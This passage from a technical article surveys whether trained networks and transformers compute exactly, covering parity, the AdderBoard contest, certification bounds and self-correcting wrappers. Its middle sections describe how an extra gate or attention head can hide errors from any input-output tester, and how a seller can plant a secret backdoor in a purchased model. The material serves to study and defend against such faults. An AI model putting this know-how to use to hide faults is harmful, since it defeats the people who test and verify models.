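For parity, the right side is close to 1 when the model is wide. A model that outputs 0 on every string also has a squared error of 1, so on long enough inputs even a tiny change to the parameters makes the model, on average, as bad as one that ignores its input. The parameter settings that solve parity are therefore isolated points at the bottom of very steep, narrow valleys. Gradient descent, which improves a model by many small steps downhill, can easily miss such a point, and a near miss is of little use on long inputs.

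For each size of change, the theorem shows that the damage appears at some length, but it does not give that length, so training may still succeed at a fixed length. In experiments by Hahn and Rofin, some runs learned parity on strings of up to 30 bits. The sharpness of these solutions increased with length, while for majority and the first bit it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly increased. In runs on 25 bits, sharpness jumped when the error dropped to zero.

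Their account also explains why a chain of thought helps. If the model writes the running parity after each bit, each new token depends on only two others, the previous parity and the next bit, so the average sensitivity of each step stays constant. Hahn and Rofin found that the solutions remained flat on strings of about 300 bits.

The theorem describes the error surface but not how training moves across it, and it covers only encoders. He and colleagues used decoders, and most of their runs with running parities as targets learned parity in a single pass. These results don't contradict the theorem, because the early targets involve few bits and may lead training towards the narrow valley. But they show that the steepness of the final solution is not enough to predict whether training will find it.

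### Seven theories against the same tasks

Sensitivity explains parity well, but parity is the task that inspired the theory. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, a preprint from October 2026, compares seven theories on 19 kinds of task, including looking up list entries, matching brackets, adding binary numbers and finding connections in graphs. Each theory classifies a task as easy or hard, and three kinds of experiment provide the outcomes:

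- Small transformers with 4 layers train and take tests at the same input size, up to 256.
- Small transformers train on sizes up to 32 and then take tests on sizes up to 256.
- Five pretrained language models answer directly, without a chain of thought, on sizes up to 128.

| Theory | Same size (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16) | Language models (17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP: programs that only count earlier tokens | 16 | 13 | 12 |
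| Star-free: hard attention to earlier tokens | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| BAPO: few bits pass from the start of the input to the end | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| MPC: machines that exchange messages in a few rounds | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| "Hard" for every task | 11 | 10 | 15 |

The table gives the number of correct predictions. Sensitivity applies to only some of the tasks, so its row gives separate totals. The last row is a simple baseline calculated from the published outcomes, rather than one of the seven theories. It beats TC0 in all three experiments, and it beats every theory for language models.

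TC0 predicts poorly because it is only an upper limit on what transformers can compute, and it classifies 17 of the 19 tasks as easy. Of the seven theories, C-RASP makes the most correct predictions in each experiment. Its programs translate directly into transformers, so every task it classifies as easy has a known transformer solution. But its programs cannot look up a token by its content, so it wrongly predicts that transformers will fail to find an earlier occurrence of a token and report what came next. Small transformers learned this task and still did it on longer inputs.

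AC0, C-RASP and star-free all correctly predict that transformers will fail at parity, but their explanation may be wrong. In these theories, parity is impossible for transformers to compute. In the experiments, however, models failed to fit even their training data. There are only 256 strings of 8 bits, yet accuracy on the training examples of that length was between 49.7% and 59.1%, even with 65,536 examples. This suggests a learning problem, and sensitivity is the only one of the seven theories that is about learning. But it classifies binary addition and several lookup tasks as easy, and small transformers failed at these too. Models could learn to check whether a graph contains a given link once they were trained on questions about every link instead of only on the final answer, much as running products helped with the group problems.

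The results depend on the setup. A task counts as solved if accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores 0%, reaches 90% in at least one run, which is far from exact computation. Allowing a chain of thought also changed the results for language models, and GPT-5 (August 2025) then solved most tasks at sizes up to 128.

Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, look for the same gap using a limit on the number of operations. A transformer performs about $T^2$ operations when it reads $T$ tokens in a single pass, so it cannot do tasks that need many more steps than that, even on average. They trained models on small problems, then allowed them a few more examples as the problems grew. The models kept their accuracy on sorting and on matching short strings, but not on finding shortest paths or maximum flows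 in networks. Both network tasks are within the limit, so the number of operations does not explain the failure.

### A rule that random examples almost never reveal

Even when training succeeds on average, the result may not be exact. György and colleagues show this with a task that a single threshold gate can do. The task is to decide whether the left of two $m$-bit binary numbers is at least as large as the right. A gate with weights $2^{m-1}, \dots, 2, 1$ for the left number, their negatives for the right number, and threshold 0 is always correct. With threshold 1, the gate checks whether the left number is strictly larger.

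The two rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which has probability $2^{-m}$ for uniformly random $m$-bit numbers. For 32-bit numbers, a model that learns the wrong rule errs on about one pair in 4.3 billion.

György and colleagues prove that an ordinary learner needs an enormous number of random examples to tell these rules apart. Their argument has three steps:

1. Suppose the learner receives fewer than $2^{m-1}$ random examples. The chance that none of them contains two equal numbers is then at least one half. In that case both rules give the same label to every example.
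2. Now exchange the symbols 0 and 1 in every input, and "yes" and "no" in every label. This turns one rule into the other. A learner that starts with no preference between symbols or between labels must therefore be as likely to return one rule as the other.
3. Such a learner returns the correct rule at most half the time when it sees no equal pair. Overall, it fails with probability at least $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$.

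For 32-bit numbers, $2^{m-1}$ is about 2.1 billion examples, and for 50-bit numbers it is about 560 trillion. But the number of examples needed for a small average error grows only slightly faster than the number of input bits. Transformers trained from scratch on a yes/no task have the symmetry that the proof uses. Fully connected networks treat all input positions alike, so for them one can swap the two numbers instead of the symbols.

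The bound does not apply to every way of training. A learner with a built-in preference for the correct rule would need no examples, and a model already trained on text no longer treats 0 and 1 alike. The proof also assumes uniformly random examples, so a designer who deliberately includes equal pairs might still succeed. But the designer has to know which cases matter, and these may be hard to find on a more complicated task.

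Training with the usual loss can also move a model away from an exact solution. György and colleagues describe an example by Van den Broeck, who set a transformer's weights so that it solved a logic problem exactly. Training it to predict the next token on more instances of the same problem made it inexact. The loss rewards confidence on the training examples, and the weights that make the model most confident on those may still give wrong answers on others.

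### When training does reach exactness

A model can learn a rule exactly from few examples if they are well chosen. György and colleagues prove that for every linear rule on $d$ bits, a maximum-margin learner can find the rule exactly from some set of at most $2d + 2$ examples. This learner picks the dividing plane farthest from the nearest examples on both sides. For comparing two 32-bit numbers, 130 well-chosen examples are enough, compared with billions of random ones. The set depends on both the rule and the learner, and they expect that a neural network with several layers would do very badly with so few examples. Even for a linear model, gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin solution slowly, and in their simulations it took a very long time to become exact on a small set of examples chosen for this purpose.

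In *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025) prove that training can produce neural networks that add and multiply binary numbers correctly on every input, with high probability over the random starting weights. The number of training examples grows only logarithmically with the number of possible inputs.

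Their result concerns fully connected two-layer networks in the limit of infinite width, where training becomes simple enough to analyse exactly. The answer comes from a large ensemble of these networks. The training data must also present the rules for individual bits separately, so the designer has to know the algorithm and break it into these rules beforehand. The proof does not cover a transformer of ordinary width that learns from random sums and products.

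## Can testing show that a model is right on every input?

People usually judge a trained model by testing it. Suppose a model has error rate $\varepsilon$ under a distribution $D$, and a tester draws $m$ inputs independently from $D$. The model passes every test with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)^m \leq e^{-\varepsilon m}.$$

If the error rate $\varepsilon$ is $3/m$ or more, the chance that the model passes all $m$ tests is at most $e^{-3}$, or about 5%. So after $m$ passes and no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about $3/m$. Here, 95% confidence means that a model with a higher error rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all $m$ tests.

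The rule works for models of any size and design, as long as nobody chose or adjusted the model using the same test inputs. It covers only the distribution that the tests came from, and it never shows that the error rate is zero. For example, the wrong comparison rule from the last section is wrong on only one in 4.3 billion pairs of 32-bit numbers, so a 95% chance of catching an error takes about 13 billion random pairs.

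### The smallest transformer that can add

Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs AdderBoard, a public contest to build a transformer that adds two numbers of up to ten digits with as few parameters as possible. The model must contain an attention layer and write the sum one digit at a time, feeding each new digit back in as input. It qualifies if it adds at least 99% of random test pairs correctly. The checking program tries 10,000 random pairs from a fixed seed and 10 edge cases, such as the largest numbers and the longest carries.

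There are $10^{20}$ possible pairs, so a model with exactly 99% accuracy is wrong on $10^{18}$ of them. The best entries get all 10,010 test cases right. By the $3/m$ rule, a perfect score on 10,000 random pairs is still consistent with an error rate as high as 3 in 10,000, or about $3 \times 10^{16}$ wrong pairs. This bound assumes that the entrant didn't use the public test pairs to improve the model.

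The edge cases add little if a model can pass the test while failing them. In a similar contest, described in Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, a model qualifies with 9,900 correct answers out of 10,010, so it could fail all ten edge cases and 100 random ones and still qualify.

The contest separates trained models from hand-set ones, whose designer chooses the weights directly. The smallest models reported so far are:

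| Parameters | Weights | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | hand-set | submitted to AdderBoard, October 2026 |
| 10 | hand-set | first on AdderBoard's list, April 2026 |
| 57 | trained | claimed by its makers, March 2026 |
| 62 | trained | first on AdderBoard's list, April 2026 |

The 5-parameter model comes from the preprint *Infinity Machine* (Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, 2026). An AI agent designed it in eight minutes, and it passed AdderBoard's check with three different seeds. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev and Claude, 2026) reports the 57-parameter model, which AdderBoard's April list doesn't include. Zarechnev credits Claude, a language model, as co-author.

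Contestants disagree about what counts as a parameter. AdderBoard counts a reused value only once and leaves out fixed formulas that mark positions. According to its own documentation, *TinyAdder*, a hand-set model with 9 parameters, stretches the counting rules. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan gives the earlier record as a disputed 6 parameters, or 10 under strict counting. In a later run, the agents cut their own model from 5 parameters to 1 by writing the other four weights into the program as constants, but a stricter count brought the total back to 5. Paradigm counts trained parameters, frozen parameters and most other stored numbers. Some of the small hand-set adders also need 64-bit numbers to work.

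### Carries that random sums almost never contain

Addition is hard mainly because of carries. A carry starts in a column whose two digits add up to at least 10, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible digit pairs. It then passes through every following column whose digits add up to exactly 9, which happens for 10 of the 100. (A column with a larger sum produces a carry whether or not one arrives.) A carry that starts in the last digit and runs through all ten columns therefore has probability

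$$0.45 \times 0.1^9 = 4.5 \times 10^{-10}.$$

About 4.5 of every $10^{10}$ random sums contain such a carry, so a test of 10,000 random sums has about a 1 in 220,000 chance of including one. The table shows how quickly carries become rarer in a random test as they get longer.

| Columns adding up to 9 that the carry passes through | Expected number of such carries in 10,000 random sums |
|---|---|
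| at least 2 | 360 |
| at least 4 | 2.7 |
| at least 6 | 0.018 |
| all 9 | 0.0000045 |

A model could get every full-length carry wrong, which is 45 billion pairs, and almost certainly pass the random part of the check.

Long carries are just as rare in random training data. Zarechnev and Claude added sums with long carries to the training mix and phased them out on a fixed schedule. A 74-parameter model then learned to add in all three training runs. With fewer long carries and a different schedule, a 75-parameter model had succeeded in only about one run in ten.

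A tester can also target the difficult sums, because it is known which ones they are. Each of the ten columns either starts a carry, passes one on or stops it, so there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ patterns. Testing one sum for each pattern would be enough if the model treats all sums with the same pattern alike, but the tester can't tell from correct answers whether it does. How much a set of tests proves depends on which other models could have passed it.

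### Certificates

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis make this precise in a preprint, *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026). Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of all functions that a class of models can compute, and let $f$ be one of them. A set $S$ of inputs, labelled with the right answers, is a certificate for $f$ if

$$\text{every } h \in \mathcal{H} \text{ with } h(x) = f(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \text{ equals } f \text{ on every allowed input.}$$

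A model from the class that passes all the tests in a certificate is certain to be exact. The certificate size is the number of examples in the smallest certificate. This definition assumes a tester who knows the task perfectly and can choose the best examples, so the certificate size is a lower limit on the number of examples any real tester needs.

Every finite class $\mathcal{H}$ contains a function with a small certificate. To find one, pick an input on which some functions in the class disagree, and keep only the functions that give the less common answer. This removes at least half of the functions. Repeating this step leaves a single function after at most $\log_2|\mathcal{H}|$ steps, and the chosen inputs are a certificate for it. For models with $B$ bits of parameters, the certificate has at most $B$ examples.

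Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also give an explicit example. The task is to decide whether a string of $n$ bits contains either exactly one 1 or only ones. A threshold circuit needs two gates for this, and the smallest certificate among all circuits with at most two gates has exactly

$$\binom{n}{2} + 2n + 2$$

examples, provided $n$ is at least 4. They are the strings with 0, 1, 2, $n-1$ or $n$ ones. For 100 bits, that makes 5,152 examples.

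### One extra gate

If the tested circuit may have three gates instead of two, the certificate for the same task must contain all $2^{100}$ strings. This follows from a theorem about threshold circuits of depth $d \geq 2$. If a circuit with $s$ gates computes $f$, then a certificate for $f$ among circuits of the same depth with up to $s+1$ gates needs at least $2^n$ examples, where $n$ is the number of input bits.

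The proof builds $2^t$ faulty circuits that are each wrong in a different place:

1. Choose $t$ of the input bits and a pattern for them. The extra gate gives weight $+1$ to the chosen bits that should be 1 and weight $-1$ to those that should be 0. Its threshold is the number of ones in the pattern. For the pattern 101, the gate outputs 1 when $x_1 - x_2 + x_3 \geq 2$, which is true only if the three bits are 1, 0 and 1.
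2. Connect this gate to the output gate with a weight larger than all the output gate's other weights and its threshold put together. When the pattern occurs, the extra gate decides the answer. Otherwise it contributes nothing, and the circuit still computes $f$.
3. Make the forced answer "yes" or "no", whichever is wrong on at least half of the inputs with that pattern.

There are $2^t$ patterns, and each input contains exactly one of them. One example can expose at most one of these faulty circuits, so a tester needs at least $2^t$ examples to rule them all out. The extra gate runs in parallel with the first layer, so the depth doesn't increase.

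The theorem applies to every function that the smaller class can compute, however simple. Some functions in the larger class still have small certificates, but all of them need the extra gate. A tester who knows only that a model is slightly bigger than necessary can't certify it with examples.

With weaker gates such as AND and OR, the same result takes two extra gates and one more layer. With gates limited to two inputs, recognising a longer pattern takes more gates, so $k$ extra gates raise the number of examples needed to only about $2^{k/4}$, up to a maximum of $2^n$.

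### One extra attention head

For transformers, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis add one attention head to the last layer and six numbers to the list the model keeps for each token. They study averaging hard attention, in which a head averages over all positions tied for the highest score.

Four of the six numbers encode what each position contributes to the pattern. The new head uses this code as follows:

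| Position | Score | Value passed on |
|---|---|---|
| not part of the pattern | 0 | 0 |
| part of the pattern, wrong bit | 2 | 0 |
| part of the pattern, right bit | 1 | 1 |

The head outputs 0 if any bit is wrong, because the wrong positions then have the highest score, and it outputs 1 if every bit is right. The last two of the six numbers each hold a copy of this result. The model's answer depends on whether a final number is negative, and each copy adds or subtracts the largest value that the number format allows. Two copies are necessary because one subtraction might leave exactly 0, which still counts as "yes".

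Outside the pattern, the model works exactly as before, so certificates again need at least $2^t$ examples. The result holds for any number of layers and any precision above a fixed minimum, but it doesn't cover softmax attention.

### A few errors or a small share of errors

The certificate still needs $2^t$ examples if the tester accepts models with fewer than $2^{n-t-1}$ wrong inputs, because each faulty circuit in the proof is wrong on at least half of the inputs that contain its pattern, which is at least $2^{n-t-1}$ inputs. For example, if the inputs have 100 bits and the tester tolerates a million wrong answers among all $2^{100}$ inputs, then $t$ can be 79, and the certificate needs at least $6 \times 10^{23}$ examples.

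Allowing a fixed share of errors makes the task much easier. If one wrong answer in 1,000 is acceptable, the same argument forces only 256 examples, however long the inputs are. Enough random examples make a certificate of this weaker kind. A setting of the parameters with an error rate above $\varepsilon$ passes $m$ random tests with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$, so some list of about

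$$m = \frac{B\ln 2}{\varepsilon}$$

examples exposes every such setting among the $2^B$ possible ones. The number of examples grows only in proportion to the model's size. But on 100-bit inputs, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 still allows about $10^{27}$ wrong answers.

Such a list is far longer than a random test of one finished model. For the model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters and an allowed error rate of 1 in 1,000, the formula gives about 78 trillion examples, and the $3/m$ rule gives 3,000. The long list works for every setting of the parameters, even one chosen after seeing the list, while the 3,000 tests support a conclusion only about a model that was finished before anyone drew them.

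### Errors that trained models hide

The faults in the proof are inserted deliberately. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also trained models in the usual way to see which errors remained. Given two binary numbers $a$ and $b$ and a proposed sum $z$, a model had to determine whether $z = a + b$. Two threshold gates are enough for this task. With a third, for each value of $a$ there is a faulty circuit that accepts every proposed sum when that value occurs. Ruling out all of these circuits for 32-bit numbers would take at least 4.3 billion test examples.

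Researchers trained 150 transformers for each of three number lengths. Each model had four layers and about 205,000 parameters, and was trained on the correct carries and column sums as well as the right answers. A model had to pass two fixed checks without a single error. At 10 and 12 bits, each check used 20,000 pairs of numbers. For each pair, the model was tested on the correct sum and every version of it with one bit flipped. At 10 bits, the two checks together contained 480,000 examples.

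They then tried the models on a quarter of all number pairs, which they had kept out of training.

| Bits per number | Held-out examples | Models with errors, of 150 | Median number of errors in these | Fewest examples that expose them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 163,840 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 3,145,728 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 12 | 58,720,256 | 44 | 15.5 | 40 |

A model could pass the checks and still make these errors. The second check at 10 bits used 240,000 examples from pairs kept out of training. If we treat the examples as independent, then by the $3/m$ rule a model that passes could still have an error rate of up to 1 in 80,000. The worst of the ten faulty models was wrong on 29 held-out examples, or about 1 in 108,000.

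At 10 bits, no two of the ten faulty models were wrong on the same held-out example. A tester who knew where the errors were could expose all ten models with ten examples. Drawing examples at random from the held-out set takes 3,010,601 of them, almost 96% of the set, to catch all ten with 95% probability. It takes so many because one model had a single error, and finding one particular example with 95% probability requires drawing 95% of the set. Catching a model with five errors, the median, with the same probability takes about 45% of the set.

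Knowing something about the task makes errors a little easier to find. The researchers narrowed the search to correct sums and sums with one of the three highest bits flipped. At 10 bits, this subset was a third of the held-out set and contained 90% of the inputs that any model got wrong. At 12 bits, the same kind of subset contained 80%, but one faulty model had no errors in it.

### Would training produce the hidden errors in the proof?

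The theorem counts every function that the larger class can compute, including many that no training run would reach. For example, a gate that overrides the rest of the circuit only when one exact pattern of many bits appears doesn't reduce the training error, so training doesn't push the model toward it. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open whether the biases of training make certification easier than their bounds suggest.

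Some of their results support this reply. Most models made no errors on the held-out examples, and the faulty ones made a few scattered errors rather than failing on a whole block of inputs. At 12 bits, some of the 44 faulty models were wrong on the same example. This would be unlikely if the errors had fallen at random among 58.7 million examples, so some inputs must be harder than others for many models. A tester who finds those inputs can catch several models at once.

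The rise from 1 to 10 to 44 faulty models also doesn't show that certificates for trained models grow exponentially, because both the checks and the training became less thorough as the numbers got longer. The first check covered 44% of the available training pairs at 8 bits, 2.7% at 10 bits and 0.17% at 12 bits. A full training run uses about 41 million examples, which covers the 8-bit training set 89 times but only a quarter of the 12-bit set. With more training and larger checks, the 12-bit models might have done as well as the 8-bit ones.

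The experiment shows that a model produced by ordinary training can pass hundreds of thousands of tests and still contain errors. These errors were mostly in different places in different models, so finding one model's errors seldom helped to find another's. Someone who sets the weights deliberately can also hide an error, since the proof in effect gives instructions for doing so.

### Proving correctness from the weights

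The theorem applies only to testers who see only inputs and outputs. Anyone who could read the weights of the circuit in the proof would notice a gate that overrides all the others. Testers can also use the weights to show that a model is right. At the start, we showed that the counting circuit for parity is exact on all $2^{10{,}000}$ strings by considering only the 10,001 possible numbers of ones.

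The 5-parameter adder allows a similar proof. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan reports only tests, but the description of the model is detailed enough to reason from. The model works from the last digit to the first. Let $s_i$ be the sum of the two input digits in column $i$, $c_i$ the carry into that column, and $o_i$ the digit that the model writes there. One attention head computes $s_i$. The other computes $(s_{i-1} - o_{i-1})/3$ from the previous column. If the previous digit is correct, then $s_{i-1} + c_{i-1} = o_{i-1} + 10c_i$, and therefore

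$$s_{i-1} - o_{i-1} = 10c_i - c_{i-1}.$$

This difference is 9 or 10 if there is a carry into column $i$, and $-1$ or 0 if there isn't. The model places its threshold at 4.5, so it always recognises the carry correctly. It then gives each digit $k$ the score

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi}{10}(s_i + c_i - k)\right),$$

which is highest when $k$ is the last digit of $s_i + c_i$, the correct answer. Each correct digit thus leads to another correct digit. The first column has no carry into it, so the model is right on all $10^{20}$ pairs. Long carries cause no difficulty because the model never has to look back more than one column.

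A complete proof also has to account for the weight that softmax attention gives to wrong positions and for the computer's rounding errors. If the attention scores follow the cosine formula that the description suggests, each neighbouring position gets less than a ten-thousandth of the weight of a correct one. The model would write a wrong digit only if these errors together shifted $s_i + c_i$ by half a unit, which leaves a large margin.

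Trained weights are seldom as tidy as hand-set ones. Zarechnev and Claude say that their trained adder uses softer carry thresholds than hand-set models do. Analysing the weights can still reveal where a model is weak. *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, for example, identifies a rare kind of sum on which a trained one-layer transformer does badly. But explaining how a model works does not by itself prove how often it is right.

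*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to name the largest of several numbers. The simplest proof runs the model on every input. This gives the exact accuracy, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the length of the list. For numbers below 100, a list of four takes 100 million runs, and a list of ten takes $10^{20}$. A shorter proof uses an explanation of how the model works to bound its behaviour on many inputs at once, and the bound is tighter when the explanation is more accurate.

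The main obstacle is the part of the weights that the explanation leaves out. The effects of this unexplained part may mostly cancel when the model runs, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all add up. The allowance grows as one part of the model feeds into the next, so large models are much harder to handle than small ones. A proven lower bound on accuracy that is below 100% also leaves open whether the model is right on every input.

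Any general method for proving that a model is right on every input probably takes exponential time on some models. A logical formula written as an AND of ORs is already a circuit of depth 2. Proving that this circuit always answers "no" means proving that the formula has no solution, and no known algorithm can do this efficiently for every formula. A short proof therefore depends on the model having a structure that someone can find and describe. The proof by columns for the 5-parameter adder takes a paragraph, whereas checking all $10^{20}$ pairs at a billion sums per second would take about 3,200 years.

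## Can a model that is usually right be made always right?

For some tasks, a little extra code can turn a program that is right on most inputs into one that is almost certain to be right on any given input. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld worked out how to do this around 1990 for numerical tasks such as modular arithmetic. The extra code, or wrapper, replaces the given input with random ones and computes the original answer from the program's answers to those, without looking inside the program or trying to find its errors. Theorists use the same technique, called random self-reduction, to prove average-case hardness.

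### Adding with an unreliable adder

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, illustrate the method with a program $P$ that adds and subtracts modulo $n$. It gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, and these inputs are scattered at random. To add $x$ and $y$, the wrapper draws a random number $u$ from 0 to $n-1$ and computes

$$P\big(P(x, +, u),\ +,\ P(y, -, u)\big).$$

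If all three calls are right, the result is $(x + u) + (y - u) = x + y$. For example, take $n = 1{,}000{,}000$, $x = 700{,}000$, $y = 450{,}000$ and $u = 612{,}345$. The inner calls give 312,345 and 837,655. These add up to 150,000 modulo a million, and so do $x$ and $y$.

When $n$ is large, each call fails with a probability of about 15%. The chance that at least one of the three fails is then at most 45%, even if the failures are related. An attempt is therefore right at least 55% of the time. The wrapper makes $s$ attempts, each with a new $u$, and returns the majority answer. By Hoeffding's inequality, this answer is wrong with probability at most

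$$e^{-2s(0.55 - 0.5)^2} = e^{-0.005s}.$$

To bring this below one in a million, 2,764 attempts are enough. A more accurate program needs far fewer:

| Error rate of each call | Failed attempts, at most | Attempts that are enough | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 45% | 2,764 | 8,292 |
| 10% | 30% | 173 | 519 |
| 5% | 15% | 57 | 171 |
| 1% | 3% | 32 | 96 |

At an error rate of one in six, the bound on failed attempts reaches 50% and the argument no longer guarantees anything.

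An unlucky series of draws can still produce a wrong answer, so the wrapper is not strictly exact. But its error probability is less than one in a million for every input, down from a worst case of 1 without the wrapper.

### Where the errors may lie

The example depends on the errors being in random places. The first call is on the pair $(x, u)$, and only $u$ is random, so if the program failed whenever the first number was $x$, the call would fail for every $u$. *Recovery Reductions, Conjectures, and Barriers* (2025) gives a general definition of random corruption, in which chance determines which inputs get wrong answers, but the wrong answers can be anything.

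Trained models do not make errors at random. Suppose a model adds six-digit numbers modulo a million and fails exactly when a carry starts in the last column and runs through all the others. It is wrong on only 4.5 pairs in a million. When the wrapper uses this model to add 999,999 and 1, the right answer is 0, and the third call has to add two random numbers whose sum is a million. Unless both end in 0, their last digits add up to 10 and the digits in every other column add up to 9, so the carry runs the whole way. About 90% of attempts fail, and extra attempts do not help. A different choice of random numbers would not help either, because the program still has to produce $x + y$ in its last call.

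Multiplication modulo $n$ has a better self-reduction. The wrapper draws $a$ and $b$ at random, sets $a' = x - a$ and $b' = y - b$, and uses

$$xy = ab + ab' + a'b + a'b'.$$

The wrapper uses the program to compute the four products, then adds them. Each of the four pairs is uniformly random over all possible pairs, so the probability that a call fails equals the program's average error rate, whichever inputs the program gets wrong. If that rate is 1%, at most 4% of attempts fail, and 33 attempts (132 calls) are enough for an error probability below one in a million on every input. The wrapper must add and subtract correctly, which is easier than multiplying.

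Self-correction therefore requires a random self-reduction for the task and a low error rate on the random inputs that the reduction produces. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld paired each corrector with a tester that checks the error rate. The user can choose how reliable the tester and corrector should be, as Warmbrand explains in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (2003).

Suppose a program is meant to compute a function with $f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y)$. A tester can draw random $x$ and $y$ and check whether the program's answers satisfy this equation. A program that nearly always passes agrees with some function of this kind on most inputs, but it may be the wrong function. For example, a program that always outputs 0 also passes, so the tester needs another check to identify the function.

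### Removing planted errors without finding them

Goldwasser and colleagues apply the idea to learned models whose developer may be dishonest. In their example, a tax authority buys a model that screens tax returns. The model is 90% accurate on random returns, but the seller has built in a secret list of people whose returns it always approves. Goldwasser and three other researchers showed in 2022 that in some cases a seller can hide such errors so well that finding them would require breaking standard encryption. The 2024 paper shows that it can still be possible to remove the errors without finding them, which Goldwasser and colleagues compare to washing off germs that nobody can see.

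They prove this for three kinds of task, always assuming uniformly random inputs and a model that is accurate on average.

One kind consists of "Fourier-heavy" functions. We can write any yes/no function of $n$ bits, with answers $1$ and $-1$, as a weighted sum of parities of different subsets of the bits. The function is $\tau$-heavy if every non-zero weight has absolute value at least $\tau$. If the true labels and the seller's model are both close enough to such a function, the seller cannot shift any weight by more than $\tau/3$. An algorithm by Goldreich and Levin can then find the parities with non-zero weight by querying the model. The buyer estimates their weights from new labelled examples and discards the model. The seller's choices have almost no effect on the result, because any sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of parities.

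Decision trees of depth at most $\log_2 n$ belong to this class, with $\tau = 2/n$. The method handles them in polynomial time, while the standard algorithm for learning them from random examples takes longer than any polynomial in $n$. However, the proof requires the model to be very accurate already. For yes/no labels, its error rate must be at most $(\tau/12)^2$, or about 1.7 errors in a million with 128 input bits and trees of depth 7.

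The other two kinds of task have real-number answers. Suppose the answer is a linear function of $n$ real numbers and the allowed inputs form a bounded region. Goldwasser and colleagues draw two points that lie on a line with $x$, each uniformly distributed over the region when considered alone. They draw a straight line through the model's answers at those points and extend it to $x$, then repeat the process and take the median. Adding the model's answers at $u$ and $x - u$ fails here because $x - u$ may lie outside the region. Even when it lies inside, its distribution depends on $x$, which an attacker may have chosen.

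In many dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume is close to its boundary. The two random points therefore tend to be close together but far from $x$, which magnifies small errors by a factor of order $n$. For a final error of at most $\delta$, the model must be accurate to within $\delta/(20n)$ on most inputs. But the method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries does not grow with $n$. For polynomials of degree $d$, it uses $d + 1$ points on the line, and the magnification grows like $(nd^2)^d$. With 100 variables and degree 3, this is 729 million, ignoring constant factors.

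Randomised smoothing, a common defence against manipulated inputs, also queries the model at several points, but all of them are near $x$. A seller who wants a wrong answer at $x$ can corrupt the model's answers throughout that neighbourhood with hardly any effect on average accuracy. Spreading the queries over the whole region avoids this problem.

The security guarantee is that the corrected answers hardly depend on which accurate model the seller supplied. These answers are right at every input only if the true labels follow the assumed kind of function everywhere. A buyer can check the model's average accuracy with a modest random sample, but usually has to assume that the task involves this kind of function. For functions without structure, Goldwasser and colleagues show that no such method can do much better than training a new model. Their paper contains proofs but no experiments,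 and they call it preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models.

### Searching for self-reductions

For about four decades, researchers had to find self-reductions by hand. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called Bitween that searches for them automatically. It runs a program at related random points such as $x + r$, $x - r$ and $r$, then looks for a short equation that links the outputs. To find one, it multiplies outputs in various combinations, fits a linear regression to the products, and drops terms with small coefficients. It then rounds the remaining coefficients to simple fractions and tries to prove the equation.

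Bitween found self-reductions for 43 of 80 functions from science and machine learning. One was for the sigmoid $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$, which many neural networks use. If $a$ stands for $\sigma(x+r)$ and $b$ for $\sigma(r)$, the equation is equivalent to

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{a(1-b)}{a(1-b) + b(1-a)}.$$

Erata and colleagues believe that this is the first known self-reduction for the sigmoid, and Bitween found it from only 15 random samples. In a second version of Bitween, a language model proposes other points at which to run the program. This version found self-reductions for 64 of the 80 functions.

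Correction requires each query to be uniformly distributed, in addition to an equation. No uniform distribution exists on the whole real line, and on an interval the distribution of $x + r$ depends on $x$, as it did for linear functions. All 80 functions have known mathematical definitions, but most tasks people give to language models do not, and nobody knows a self-reduction for those tasks.

### A million moves without an error

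Without a self-reduction, one can still ask a model the same question several times and take a vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has $2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. In earlier experiments, leading language models reliably solved the puzzle only up to five or six disks when they had to write out all the moves.

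Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of gpt-4.1-mini, a relatively small OpenAI model. The prompt contained the current position and the previous move, and the model had to write the next move and the resulting position. The system discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. It kept sampling until one answer had $k = 3$ more votes than any other, then passed that answer's position to the next call.

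Suppose each vote is independently right with probability $p$, and all wrong votes agree with one another. The right answer then wins a step with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

The per-step error rate was on the order of 1 in 1,000. With exactly that rate, the chance of getting every move right depends dramatically on $k$:

| Required lead $k$ | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
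|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | $10^{-456}$ |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

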